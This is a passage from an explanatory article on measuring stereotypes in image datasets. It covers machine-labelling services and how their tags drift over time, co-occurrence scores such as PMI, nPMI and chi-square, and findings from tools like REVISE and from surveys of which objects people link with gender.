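Comparing groups within the same region removes the gap in this example. This is difficult with real datasets because most web pictures have no reliable record of where they were taken. The country of the website is only a rough substitute, since a British newspaper may publish photographs from Kenya. Household income is even harder to establish, because the analyst could usually only guess it from the same furnishings that the service has trouble recognising. Comparing objects by perceived gender is less affected by this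 problem, provided that men and women appear in similar proportions in each country's pictures. For ethnicity, an audit that ignores location can't distinguish a stereotype in the dataset from regional differences in the service's accuracy.

### Changes from one year to the next

Services also change over time. In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues repeated the October 2018 test of the 597 portraits in August 2021. The photographs were the same, so any change in the tags had to come from the services or the way the researchers queried them.

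| Service | Different tags in 2018 | Different tags in 2021 | No longer seen | Newly seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32 | 46 | 10 | 24 |
| Clarifai | 95 | 77 | 30 | 12 |
| Google | 48 | 66 | 17 | 35 |
| Imagga | 54 | 57 | 7 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 71 | 62 | 9 | 0 |

Many of the new tags at Amazon and Google named clothing, and the number of clothing tags at Google rose from one to eleven. Someone who labelled one dataset in 2018 and another in 2021 could therefore have mistaken the change in tags for a greater focus on clothing in the second dataset. Amazon's results no longer included "afro hairstyle" or "mohawk", while Google's now included "cornrows".

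The largest reversal was in the gender words among Amazon's general image labels, which are separate from the gender field in its face records. Barlas and colleagues counted a portrait as tagged "woman" if it had more feminine than masculine tags. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of women tagged correctly fell from 87% to 43%, while the share of men tagged correctly rose from 23% to 82%. In 2018 the tags indicated 329 women and 67 men, with the rest unclear. In 2021 they indicated roughly 130 women and 260 men, based on the published accuracy figures. An audit that took perceived gender from these labels would have reported mostly women in 2018 and mostly men in 2021 for the same set of portraits.

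Google's change was more visible because the company had announced that it would replace "man" and "woman" with neutral labels such as "person". But when Barlas and colleagues checked in 2021, "person" did not appear for any of the 597 people, although it had in 2018. They caution that a tag missing from their results may still be in the service's vocabulary, perhaps with too low a score to appear for these portraits. New labels such as "human body" and "mammal" could also have pushed "person" off the list, which Google limits to ten labels.

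Google usually gives notice of a new model, but the notice contains little that an auditor could use. The release notes for the August 2024 label model describe it as "improved" and don't list any words that Google added or dropped. Customers could try the new model for 90 days before it became the default, and could then request the old one for another 90. On that schedule, the old model became unavailable around February 2025, so nobody can now reproduce its counts by resubmitting the pictures.

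Some changes may come without notice. In *Model changes*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the service no longer returned localised objects that it had returned around June 2021. According to the reply, the release notes show no change to the default model. This is one user's report, and something other than a model change could be the cause, but an outsider can't tell without saved responses from both dates.

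A new model can also change a count without changing the words the service returns. When Google updated its text-recognition model in 2021, Google Cloud's *Service announcements* (2021) warned that the distribution of confidence scores would change, and included graphs of the errors at different thresholds. The release notes have no such warning for the label and object models. If their scores shifted in the same way, a threshold of 0.6 would keep a different share of labels after the update. Google rates the emotions in its face records in five steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which it says are meant to keep results stable when models change, but it gives only raw scores for labels and objects.

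### Cost and availability

For a large dataset, the labelling service is much cheaper than human workers. According to *Cloud Vision 价格*, a Chinese-language edition of its price list, Google Cloud charges nothing for the first 1,000 pictures each month and then applies two rates for each feature. The totals below are for 400 million pictures, about the size of LAION-400M, sent in one month.

| Feature | Per 1,000 pictures, up to 5 million | Per 1,000 pictures after that | Total |
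|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | $1.50 | $1.00 | About $402,000 |
| Localised objects | $2.25 | $1.50 | About $604,000 |
| Faces | $1.50 | $0.60 | About $244,000 |

All three features together would cost about $1.25 million at these rates, which Google may since have changed, not including the cost of assigning perceived gender. For comparison, Barlas and colleagues paid crowdworkers in India 20 cents to describe one picture with ten words or phrases. At that price, one human description of each picture would cost $80 million, about 200 times as much as Google's image labels.

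A university group could more easily afford a random sample. Image labels for a million pictures would cost about $1,500, and that many pictures are enough to measure most common associations. A larger sample would mainly help to measure rare combinations.

A vision service can also become unavailable. The 2018 test included IBM's Watson service, but the repeat did not, because IBM had stopped accepting new users in January 2021 and planned to close the service at the end of that year. Google Cloud's page for announcing deprecations and mandatory migrations lists no plan to retire its Vision service. But the models behind that service keep changing, so the model used in an audit can disappear while the service stays open under the same name.

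### What an audit needs to record

For other people to check or repeat a count, the audit should record:

- the service and the exact features requested, since "Google Cloud Vision" alone could mean image labels, localised objects or both;
- the model version, and the dates of the first and last requests, because Google's version names "latest", "stable" and "legacy" refer to different models at different times;
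- the confidence threshold and the limit on results, both as sent to the service and as applied afterwards;
- the table that groups the service's words into categories;
- the raw responses, including any errors.

The raw responses are the most valuable item, because they let others apply a different threshold or grouping without access to the old model. They take up manageable space. The GDELT Project reports 8.9 terabytes for nearly half a billion pictures, or about 18 kilobytes each, and its responses include many more features than a co-occurrence count needs. Saved responses contain only what the service returned, so it makes sense to request a low threshold and a high limit at the start and filter later.

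In a long project, an analyst also needs to check whether the service has changed its label model. GDELT began sending pictures to Google in December 2015, so its archive spans at least one such change, in June 2017. An analyst can detect a change by sending the same few hundred pictures at the start, at regular intervals and at the end. If their labels change partway through, the analyst can either relabel the earlier pictures with the new model or count the two periods separately.

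## Turning labels into co-occurrence scores

Once each picture has a perceived identity and a list of object categories, the analyst can count how often each identity appears with each object and score the association using one of several formulas. Different formulas can rank the same objects in opposite orders. The invented dataset below has 10,000 pictures with one person in each.

| | With a bicycle | Without a bicycle | Total |
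|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived men | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 |
| Perceived women | 100 | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

A bicycle appears in 5% of the men's pictures and 2.5% of the women's, so men's pictures are twice as likely to include one. Of the 400 bicycle pictures, 300 are of men, a share of 0.75. On its own, this share overstates the association, because men have a base rate of 0.60 and would be in most of the bicycle pictures even if gender and bicycles were unrelated.

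Pointwise mutual information (PMI) takes the base rates into account. For a group g and an object o, the formula is:

PMI(g, o) = ln [ P(g, o) / (P(g) × P(o)) ]

Here P(g, o) is the share of pictures that show both, while P(g) and P(o) are the shares that show each. A score of zero means that the pair appears exactly as often as expected by chance. Men appear with bicycles in 3% of the pictures, compared with 0.60 × 0.04 = 2.4% expected by chance. The ratio is 1.25, and its natural logarithm gives a score of 0.22. Women appear with bicycles in 1% of the pictures, compared with an expected 1.6%, which gives a score of −0.47. The gap between the two scores is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so it gives the same information as the ratio of the rates at which bicycles appear with men and with women.

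Normalised PMI (nPMI) divides PMI by −ln P(g, o), which is larger for rarer pairs. The result runs from −1, for features that never appear together, to 1, for features that appear only together. Men and bicycles score 0.06, and women and bicycles score −0.10. These scores are small, but a common group can never score close to 1. Even if all 400 bicycle pictures showed men, the score would be only 0.16, because most pictures of men would still have no bicycle.

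The chi-square statistic measures the evidence for an association. If gender and bicycles were unrelated, the analyst would expect 240 men and 160 women with bicycles, and 5,760 men and 3,840 women without. Each observed count differs from its expected count by 60. Squaring each difference, dividing the square by the expected count and adding the four results gives about 39. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about four times in ten billion.

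| Score | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | 5% and 2.5% | How often do each group's pictures include a bicycle? |
| Ratio of rates | 2 | How many times as often do men's pictures include one? |
| Male share | 0.75, against a base rate of 0.60 | Who appears in the bicycle pictures? |
| PMI | 0.22 and −0.47 | How far is each pair from what chance predicts? |
| nPMI | 0.06 and −0.10 | How far is each pair from chance, allowing for how rare it is? |
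| Chi-square | 39 | Could chance alone explain the difference? |

All of these scores ignore how far the bicycle is from the person.

### The bias score and its cut-off

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed a widely used score based on the share of an object's pictures that show each group. They wanted to test whether trained models exaggerate the imbalances in their training data. The score is:

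b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [sum of c(o, g′) over all groups g′]

In this formula, c(o, g) is the number of times the object appears with the group. The bicycle's score for men is 300 / (300 + 100) = 0.75. Zhao and colleagues treat an object as leaning towards a group if its score for that group is above 1 divided by the number of groups, which is 0.5 for two genders. They applied the score to 66 kinds of object in COCO, taking gender from the captions, and found that 86.6% of them leaned towards men.

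A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if the dataset has equal numbers of men and women. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed the problem in COCO, where about 71% of the gendered pictures show men. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so a 0.5 cut-off labels ovens as male. But men with ovens make up 1.03% of the pictures, about 20% less than the 1.29% expected by chance. The same figures imply that an oven is nearly twice as likely to appear in a woman's picture as in a man's.

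Ovens are unlikely to be the only case. Zhao and colleagues report that 37.9% of the objects had a male score of at least 0.7. Nearly half scored between 0.5 and 0.7, so they count as leaning towards men even though men's share of their pictures is below the base rate. Most of COCO's apparent male lean may therefore reflect the number of men in the dataset.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) corrects the score for group size by multiplying the count for women by the ratio of men's to women's pictures before calculating the share. For the bicycle, this gives 300 / (300 + 1.5 × 100) = 0.67. A score of 0.5 now means that the rates for men and women are equal, however many pictures there are of each. The oven's score falls from 0.56 to about 0.34. The paper studied generated images and used equal numbers of masculine and feminine prompts, so the correction made no difference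 to its results, but it matters much more for collected photographs.

The correction moves the neutral point but does not change the order of the objects. The original score, the corrected score, the ratio of rates and the PMI gap all increase with an object's ratio of men's pictures to women's pictures, so an analyst who only wants to rank objects from most male to most female can use any of the four.

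### Comparing measures on Open Images

Other measures do change the order. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) compared ten of them on Open Images, an image dataset with nearly 20,000 different labels. They took the labels that a classifier had predicted for each picture, including "man" and "woman". For each remaining label, they subtracted its association with one gender from its association with the other to get an "association gap". They then sorted the labels by this gap and compared the order across measures.

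The choice of measure had a large effect on which labels ranked highest. The Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which measures how far two sets of pictures overlap, shared only seven of its top 100 labels with a squared version of PMI. The two lists differed mainly in how common their labels were.

| Measure | What it compares | Number of pictures per label in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PMI gap | The ratio of the two rates, as a logarithm | 15 to 10,551 |
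| nPMI gap, pair version | PMI scores divided by −ln P(g, o) | 34 to 270,748 |
| nPMI gap, object version | PMI scores divided by −ln P(o) | 35 to 562,445 |
| Demographic parity gap | The difference between the two rates | 6,104 to 785,045 |

The labels most skewed towards women show the same pattern. Demographic parity picked out "happiness" and "fashion" (more than 100,000 pictures each). PMI picked out "treggings" (126 pictures) and "Dido flip", a hairstyle (140 pictures). The pair version of nPMI included both "Dido flip" and "long hair" (56,832 pictures).

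Adding two more objects to the bicycle dataset helps to explain why this happens. Each gap below is the men's score minus the women's.

| Object | Men's pictures | Women's pictures | Difference in rates | PMI gap | nPMI gap, pair version | nPMI gap, object version | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2,400 | 1,200 | 10 points | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 104 |
| Bicycle | 300 | 100 | 2.5 points | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 39 |
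| Unicycle | 8 | 1 | 0.1 points | 1.67 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 3 |

The difference in rates puts the tree first and the unicycle last, because an object that appears in 0.1% of pictures can't produce a difference of several percentage points. The PMI gap reverses the order. Its formula doesn't depend on how common the object is, but a rare object can easily have only one picture with one of the genders, which makes the ratio extreme. Both versions of nPMI divide by a larger number when the object or pair is rarer, which gives the three objects similar scores. A list of the top labels is therefore likely to contain both common and rare ones.

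Aka and colleagues favour nPMI for this reason. They want an audit to flag common labels with moderate skews as well as rare labels with large ones. The usual alternative, sorting labels into bands by frequency, requires a separate threshold for each band. Aka and colleagues also released a tool for exploring nPMI scores in TensorBoard, a program for inspecting machine-learning models.

This is a good argument for using nPMI to decide which labels to look at first, but it doesn't show that the highest-ranked ones are the most strongly stereotyped. Aka and colleagues had no complete set of correct labels to check against, and they leave that comparison to future work. nPMI also doesn't remove the noise from rare labels. Its top 100 still included at least one label that appeared with "man" in a single picture.

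Aka and colleagues print the nPMI denominators without the minus sign. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so anyone who copies the formulas as printed will get a negative score for a positive association.

Aka and colleagues wanted to find associations that a model had learned, so they used predicted labels for both the people and everything else. The same formulas work for auditing a dataset with a commercial labelling service, but they can't separate what the pictures show from what the service tends to predict.

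### Choices that change the result

#### Pictures or people

Counting people instead of pictures gives group photographs more weight. Suppose the bicycle dataset gains ten photographs of women's cycling teams, with eight women in each. Women's bicycle rate rises from 2.5% to 2.7% (110 of 4,010) if we count pictures, but to 4.4% (180 of 4,080), close to the men's 5%, if we count people. Counting people also makes the chi-square test overstate the strength of the evidence, because the test treats the eight teammates in a photograph as eight independent observations.

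The base rate has to use the same unit as the count. One compromise is to label each picture with the gender of its most prominent person. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) does this for COCO using the person with the largest bounding box, on the assumption that captions mostly describe that person. It also has a separate "both" category.

#### Mixed pictures

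Zhao and colleagues followed the usual COCO caption rule and left out mixed pictures. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues generated about 3.2 million images and kept 2.3 million after removing those with no people or with people of different genders. The filter simplifies the arithmetic because every remaining picture belongs to one group. If a picture can count for both groups, the two rows of the bicycle table overlap and the ordinary chi-square test no longer applies.

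The drawback is that the filter removes far more pictures of some objects than of others. Wedding cakes probably appear mostly with couples, so the filter could remove most of their pictures while barely affecting skateboards. In the LAION-400M audit by Girrbach and colleagues, 17% of pictures showed both men and women. At that rate, an analyst could reasonably report the mixed pictures as a third group.

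#### Pictures without people

PMI also depends on whether the dataset includes pictures without people. Suppose the analyst adds 10,000 of these to the bicycle dataset, and 800 of them show a parked bicycle. Bicycles now appear in 6% of all pictures. The men's rate of 5% is below this average, so their PMI falls from 0.22 to −0.18, and bicycles appear negatively associated with men as well as women, even though the pictures of people haven't changed.

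The PMI gap remains 0.69 because the overall bicycle rate cancels out when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. But the nPMI gap falls from 0.17 to 0.12 in the pair version and rises from 0.22 to 0.25 in the object version. To compare men and women, it makes sense to calculate every probability only from pictures with people. Two nPMI results are hard to compare unless both audits did this.

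#### Rare objects

The unicycle has the largest PMI gap of the three objects, but the evidence for that gap is weak. If gender and unicycles were unrelated, men would appear in at least eight of the nine pictures about 7% of the time. Without the one picture of a woman, the PMI for women would be minus infinity, because the formula would take the logarithm of zero. Analysts can avoid this by adding a small number to each count, but the choice of number affects where rare objects rank.

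Most studies set a minimum count instead. Zhao and colleagues dropped objects that appeared fewer than 100 times with a man or woman, which reduced COCO's 80 categories to 66. Wu and colleagues usually required an object to appear at least 20 times with one of the genders they compared. Requiring a minimum for each gender separately would be a mistake, because it would exclude some of the strongest associations in the data. For example, a minimum of 20 for each would exclude an object that appeared with 500 men and 10 women.

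#### Thousands of tests

If an analyst tests 10,000 labels at the usual 5% level, about 500 will look significant even if none is associated with gender. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, this raises the required chi-square value from about 4 to about 21, which is still well below the 39 for "bicycle".

A less strict method is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. Holman and Morandin (2019), in *Researchers collaborate with same-gendered colleagues more often than expected*, applied this kind of correction when they tested about 2,000 scientific journals for a link between the genders of co-authors. This method suits an audit whose results people will review by hand, because the reviewers can tolerate a few false leads. The analyst should apply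 either correction to every word tested, including words left out of the published table because they looked uninteresting.

#### Effect size or p-value

In a large dataset, almost any difference is statistically significant. If there were ten million pictures, still 60% of them of men, and bicycles appeared in 4.1% of the men's pictures and 4.0% of the women's, the chi-square value would be about 62. That is higher than the 39 for the original table, although the ratio of the rates would have fallen from 2 to 1.025. A ranking by p-value would put this trivial difference above the large one. Wu and colleagues report p-values below 0.00001 for every comparison of objects across the genders in their prompts, which is strong evidence that some difference exists but doesn't measure its size.

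Ranking by effect size has the opposite weakness, as the unicycle shows. A confidence interval for the ratio of rates helps with both problems:

| Object | Ratio of rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Tree | 1.3 | 1.26 to 1.41 |
| Unicycle | 5.3 | 0.7 to 43 |

Ranking by whichever end of the interval is closer to 1 puts the bicycle first and the tree second, and leaves out the unicycle because its interval includes 1. This seems better than ranking by the ratio or the p-value alone. But the intervals cover only chance variation, so they would be just as narrow if the labelling service had missed half of the women's bicycles.

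### People who appear with other people

The same audit can also measure which people appear together, but this requires a different baseline, calculated only from pictures with exactly two people. Let p be the share of those people who are perceived as men. If gender has no effect on who appears with whom, the probability that the first person is a man and the second a woman is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the expected share of mixed pairs is 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.6, this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%.

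Suppose that the analyst has 1,000 of these pictures, and only 40% of them show a man and a woman.

| Pair | Expected | Observed | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men | 360 | 400 | 1.11 |
| A man and a woman | 480 | 400 | 0.83 |
| Two women | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |

There are 17% fewer mixed pairs than expected. The ratio is higher for pairs of women than for pairs of men because fewer pairs of women were expected, not because women keep to themselves more. The pictures contain 1,200 men and 800 women however they are paired, so 80 fewer mixed pairs always means 40 more pairs of men and 40 more pairs of women. Those 40 are a larger proportion of the 160 expected pairs of women than of the 360 expected pairs of men.

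#### Why single-person pictures must be left out

A picture of one person cannot show a mixed pair. If the 1,000 pictures above came from a dataset that also had 9,000 pictures showing one person each, the mixed share of the whole dataset would be 4%. Comparing this with 48% would wrongly suggest that men and women hardly ever appear together.

This mistake is easy to make with the figures for LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues classified 42% of the boxes around people as men and 35% as women, and the formula gives about 50% for that mix. The 17% of pictures that showed both genders can't be compared with that 50%, because many of the pictures show only one person. The 17% figure therefore doesn't show whether men and women appear together less often than chance predicts.

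The value of p should also come from the two-person pictures. If men appear alone more often than women do, they could make up 60% of the people in the dataset but only half of those in pairs. The expected share of mixed pairs would then be 50%.

Larger groups need their own baselines. The chance that a group of k people includes both genders is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.6, this is 72% for three people and 84% for four. An analyst who combines all group sizes could mistake a dataset with more large groups for one in which men and women mix more.

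#### Families, teams and workplaces

Real people don't pair up at random, so an accurate set of photographs would not match the formula. For *World-wide Evidence for Gender Difference in Sociality* (2022), observers recorded about 1.2 million people in public places around the world. They saw 51,033 groups of two women and 41,416 groups of two men, although they recorded slightly more men than women overall. An audit could therefore find more pairs of women than the formula predicts simply because photographers captured what was in front of them.

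Combining settings with different proportions of men can also produce a shortage of mixed pairs, even when people pair at random within each setting. Suppose half of the two-person pictures come from building sites, where 80% of the people are men, and half from schools, where 40% are. Random pairing gives 32% mixed pairs on the building sites and 48% in the schools. Overall, 40% of pairs are mixed and 60% of people are men, as in the invented example, but here the difference between settings accounts for the whole shortage.

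Holman and Morandin call this the Wahlund effect, after a similar effect in population genetics. They measured how much more often researchers publish with co-authors of their own gender than chance predicts. Their score was 0.126 when they combined papers from all fields and years, almost double the median of 0.070 for individual journals. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* adjusts for the different proportions of men and women in each subfield. After this adjustment, random pairing in molecular and cell biology would produce only about 3% more mixed-gender collaborations than the study observed.

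An analyst can apply the same idea to pictures by calculating the expected mixed share for each type of scene, such as offices, kitchens and sports fields, and then averaging the results. If the shortage disappears, the dataset may still be stereotyped. For example, it may show men on building sites and women in schools. The analyst should report that as an association between people and places.

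Families and couples usually push the mixed share up. Suppose a quarter of the two-person pictures show a couple consisting of a man and a woman. If 48% of all pairs are mixed, as the formula predicts for p = 0.6, then only about 31% of the remaining pairs are mixed. The overall share would match the prediction even though friends and colleagues appeared mostly with their own gender. Single-sex sports teams lower the mixed share, and could push it below the prediction even if everyone else paired at random.

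#### Pairings in real photographs

Few studies measure these pairings in real image collections. The closest match is *Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily* (Veldt, Benson and Kleinberg, 2021), which studies homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. The paper analysed photographs from three searches on the photo-sharing site Flickr, for weddings, families and groups in general, and compared the gender mix with chance separately for each group size.

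In wedding photographs of two people, same-gender pairs were much rarer than expected by chance, presumably because many of the pictures show a bride and groom. In photographs of three or four people, all-male and all-female groups were more common than expected at weddings but less common than expected in family photographs. In family photographs of four people, two of each gender was the most over-represented mix.

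Veldt and colleagues also broke the groups down into pairs, as a simple co-occurrence count would. In the wedding photographs, 57% of men's companions and 55% of women's shared their gender, slightly more than the expected 50%. These combined figures give no sign of the bride and groom pairs. An audit that counts every pair of people in every picture would have the same problem.

They also proved that some patterns are impossible. For example, in groups of three, men and women cannot both exceed chance in every type of group where they are the majority. If an audit finds that majority-female groups are all over-represented and majority-male groups are not, this mathematical constraint may partly explain the difference.

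In *Wearing Many (Social) Hats*, Zhong, Chang and colleagues (2017) came closer to the machine-labelled method by using face analysis services from Face++ and Microsoft on the profile pictures of people with accounts on several social networks. For pictures with two faces, they worked out which face belonged to the account holder and classified the other person as "elder" or "younger" if the age gap was more than 20 years, and otherwise as the same or a different gender. Men appeared more often with younger people and with women of their own generation, while women appeared more often with other women. The results were statistically significant only for Facebook.

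Zhong and colleagues compared male users with female users, but neither group with random pairing. People also choose their own profile pictures, so the results mainly show how users present themselves. Other research on pairs uses generated images. For example, *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) asks image generators for two people in roles that run against gender stereotypes. For a web-scale dataset of real photographs, an analyst would have to establish the normal pattern of pairings for each scene before calling a departure from it a stereotype.

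## What the counts have found, and which findings are stereotypes

Some of the most detailed published counts come from *REVISE*, which is both a paper and a free tool for examining image datasets. The tool uses a dataset's existing annotations to list patterns that look unusual, so the user doesn't need to suspect a particular bias beforehand. For COCO, the objects came from the dataset's hand annotations rather than a commercial service, so the object findings aren't affected by such a service's labeling errors. Gender came from the captions, skin tone from labels on a six-point scale, and scene type from a model that sorted the pictures into 16 kinds.

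### Scenes and objects

| Dataset | Perceived group | Scenes the group appears in more often | Objects it appears with more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Women | Indoor scenes, such as shopping and dining | Furniture, accessories and appliances |
| COCO | Men | Sports fields; water, ice and snow | Sports equipment and vehicles |
| COCO | People with lighter skin | Homes and hotels | Furniture, specifically beds and couches |
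| COCO | People with darker skin | Outdoor transport | Vehicles, specifically motorcycles and buses |
| Open Images | Women | – | Cosmetics, dolls and washing machines |
| Open Images | Men | – | Rugby balls, beer and bicycles |

*REVISE* observes that COCO's gender patterns reflect stereotypes in many societies. The tool tested many more combinations than the table lists. The table includes only statistically significant results that the researchers found interesting, so it shows that these skews exist but not what share of the objects in either dataset is skewed.

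The skin tone results are harder to interpret because skin tone is correlated with location in COCO. Among pictures with a known location, 85.5% of those showing people with lighter skin come from North America and Europe, compared with 58.2% for darker skin. Within the United States, 92.7% of the pictures of people with darker skin come from urban areas, compared with 84.4% for lighter skin. Cities have more buses, so part of the link between darker skin and vehicles could arise because more of these pictures were taken in cities.

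Some skews don't involve a social group. People appear in 15% of COCO's pictures with broccoli and 56% of those with hot dogs, compared with 43% of its food pictures overall. This may be because people eat hot dogs by hand, while broccoli sits on a plate. The tool suggests searching for more pictures of people with healthy food. That could help a developer who wants a more varied dataset, but the original pattern is not a stereotype about people.

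### Size and position in the frame

A simple count doesn't distinguish a woman in the foreground from one in the far background. *REVISE* therefore measured how much of the picture each person fills and how far they are from the centre, as rough indicators of who the picture is about. In COCO, men filled about twice as much of the picture as women and were closer to the centre, with an average distance of 0.36, compared with 0.51 for women.

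Researchers often measure gaps like these with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. It was 0.71 for size and 0.63 for position. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Differences in scene seem unlikely to explain why men look larger, because men's pictures more often show sports fields, where photographers usually stand well back.

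People with darker skin tended to appear smaller and further from the centre. The evidence is much stronger for size. Chance alone would produce a size trend this clear about twice in ten million times, compared with 14 times in 1,000 for the position trend.

### Standing near an object and using it

To separate people who are using an object from people who are merely near it, *REVISE* calculates a distance score:

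distance = (distance between the centres of the person and the object) / √(area of the person × area of the object)

Both areas are fractions of the whole picture. An object far behind the person looks small, which raises the score, so a low score suggests that the person is using the object.

Counts alone can miss differences in how men and women are shown with an object. In Open Images, the number of pictures with an organ (the musical instrument) did not differ significantly between men and women, but the distance between the person and the organ did. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they saw that the men tended to be playing the organ, while the women were often just in the same room.

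To check that distance is a reasonable substitute for interaction, the researchers hand-labelled pictures of six objects, using 27 to 135 pictures for each. They then chose the cut-off for each object that best separated people who were using it from people who were not. The average accuracy across the two classes was 88% for guitars, 78% for books, 71% for cars and dogs, and 67% for balls and tables, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same pictures they used to measure accuracy. Balls and tables are difficult because a player can be some distance from the ball, and someone sitting at a table may be doing something else.

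The formula as printed also has a flaw, because the score rises when the same scene is photographed from further away. Suppose a woman fills 20% of a picture, her bicycle fills 5%, and their centres are 0.3 apart on a scale where the picture is 1 unit wide. The score is 0.3 / √(0.20 × 0.05) = 3. If the photographer stands twice as far away, the gap halves to 0.15 and each area falls to a quarter. The score is now 0.15 / √(0.05 × 0.0125) = 6, although the woman hasn't moved. Taking the square root of the denominator once more would remove the effect. The uncorrected score tends to place a group further from its objects if photographers show that group smaller, as they do with women in COCO. The organ finding is more credible than the formula alone would make it, because somebody also looked at the pictures.

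Men and women can be portrayed differently even when they appear with the same object. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell pictures of men from pictures of women when both contained the same object, then examined the pictures it classified most confidently. Men in sports uniforms tended to be playing outdoor sports such as baseball, while women were playing indoor sports such as basketball or wearing swimsuits. Men with flowers were in formal, official settings, while women with flowers were in staged scenes or paintings.

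### Captions in Know Your Data

Google's Know Your Data, a website for exploring image datasets, shows how often two features occur together compared with chance. Díaz and Denton (2021), in *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data*, used it to examine COCO Captions, a dataset with five human-written captions for each picture. The site's Relations tab is a grid in which each cell gives the observed and expected counts for a pair of features. The cell is blue if the pair occurs more often than chance predicts and orange if it occurs less often. For example, "attractive" occurs with "male", "man" or "boy" 12 times, against about 60 expected, a ratio of 0.2. It occurs with "female", "woman" or "girl" 2.62 times as often as expected.

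Know Your Data also includes labels from Google Cloud Vision, which an analyst could use for a machine-labelled count. Díaz and Denton chose to use captions for both halves of every pair they report, so their findings are not evidence about how well Cloud Vision works for such counts.

They first filtered for words containing "-ing", a quick way to find activities. "Shopping" and "cooking" occurred more with words for women, and "skateboarding", "surfing" and "snowboarding" more with words for men. This agrees with the indoor and outdoor split that *REVISE* found in the same dataset using annotated objects and predicted scenes. However, the two analyses are not independent, because both took gender from the captions.

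"Beautiful", "pretty" and "sexy" also occurred more with words for women, but these words express the annotator's opinion. Annotators could produce this result even if the men and women in the pictures were equally good-looking. Adding more pictures of men would not solve this problem, so Díaz and Denton suggest giving annotators guidelines on how to describe people.

The main finding for age is that annotators rarely described anyone as an older adult in captions about activities, and "elderly", "old" and "older" tended not to occur with verbs for physical movement. The dataset may contain few older people, or annotators may not mention that someone is old. Words are also ambiguous. When Díaz and Denton opened the pictures for "old" and "running", they found several locomotives and no older people. Without that check, an analyst might have counted the trains as older people running.

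Google no longer appears to maintain Know Your Data. Its People + AI Research team has archived the public code repository, PAIR-code's *Know Your Data* (2021), which hasn't changed since 29 October 2022. The repository contains only the website and user documentation, so its being archived doesn't show whether the hosted tool still runs. Díaz and colleagues still cited Know Your Data as an example of analysis software in 2024. *REVISE* would be a safer choice for a new audit because it runs on the user's computer and accepts any image dataset, whereas Know Your Data supported only a few.

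### Which objects people regard as stereotypes

Researchers have often decided for themselves which of these skews are stereotypes. For *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) instead recruited 40 women and 40 men online in the United States and asked whether each of COCO's 80 kinds of object is stereotypically associated with men, women or neither. The question was about stereotypes that Americans hold, not the participants' own beliefs. Between 11 and 30 people judged each object.

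Of the 80 objects, there were 13 that more than half of the people asked linked with a gender, and 18 that nobody linked with either. Men and women largely agreed.

| Object | Linked it with women | Linked it with men |
|---|---|---|
| Handbag | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Hair dryer | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Wine glass | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Oven | 12 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Refrigerator | 2 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
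| Couch | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Bicycle | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Bus | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Motorcycle | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Truck | 0 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

These answers suggest that the broad categories in the *REVISE* results obscure differences between the objects in them. Women appear more often with appliances and men with vehicles, but hardly anyone regards refrigerators or buses as gendered. The male skew for bicycles in Open Images doesn't match a stereotype either, because 17 of the 20 people asked linked bicycles with neither gender.

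Researchers' intuitions also rarely matched the stereotypes people reported. Zhao and colleagues had treated knives, forks and spoons as stereotypically female, and keyboards and computer mice as stereotypically male. Of 22 people, only one linked knives with women, and two linked them with men. One in 26 linked forks with women. Nobody linked spoons or keyboards with either gender, and only one person linked "mouse" with a gender, choosing women.

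For a second survey, Wang and colleagues recruited 60 women and 60 men to judge the 600 kinds of object in Open Images, aiming for about ten judgements of each. For 249 of the objects (42%, against 16% in COCO), more than half of the people asked linked the object with a gender. Open Images has more cosmetics and clothes, which may explain some of the difference. *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the same research, gives another likely reason. In the COCO survey, but not the Open Images one, linking an object with a gender led to follow-up questions, so participants could save time by answering "neither".

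The number of objects that count as stereotypes therefore depends partly on the questionnaire and the 50% cut-off. The handbag would pass under any sensible rule, but the oven only just passes, with 12 of 23 people, and a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 33% to 71% of the population.

#### Why people see a stereotype, and whether they think it does harm

In the COCO survey, people who marked an object explained why, and one of the researchers sorted the explanations into types. The most common type (45%) was descriptive, for example that women often carry handbags. Another 22% referred to an occupation or role, such as cooking for the family, and 11% to a character trait. People also gave different reasons for the same answer. Their reasons for linking cats with women included the phrase "cat lady", the belief that women prefer cats to dogs, and the use of "kitten"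 as a word for women.

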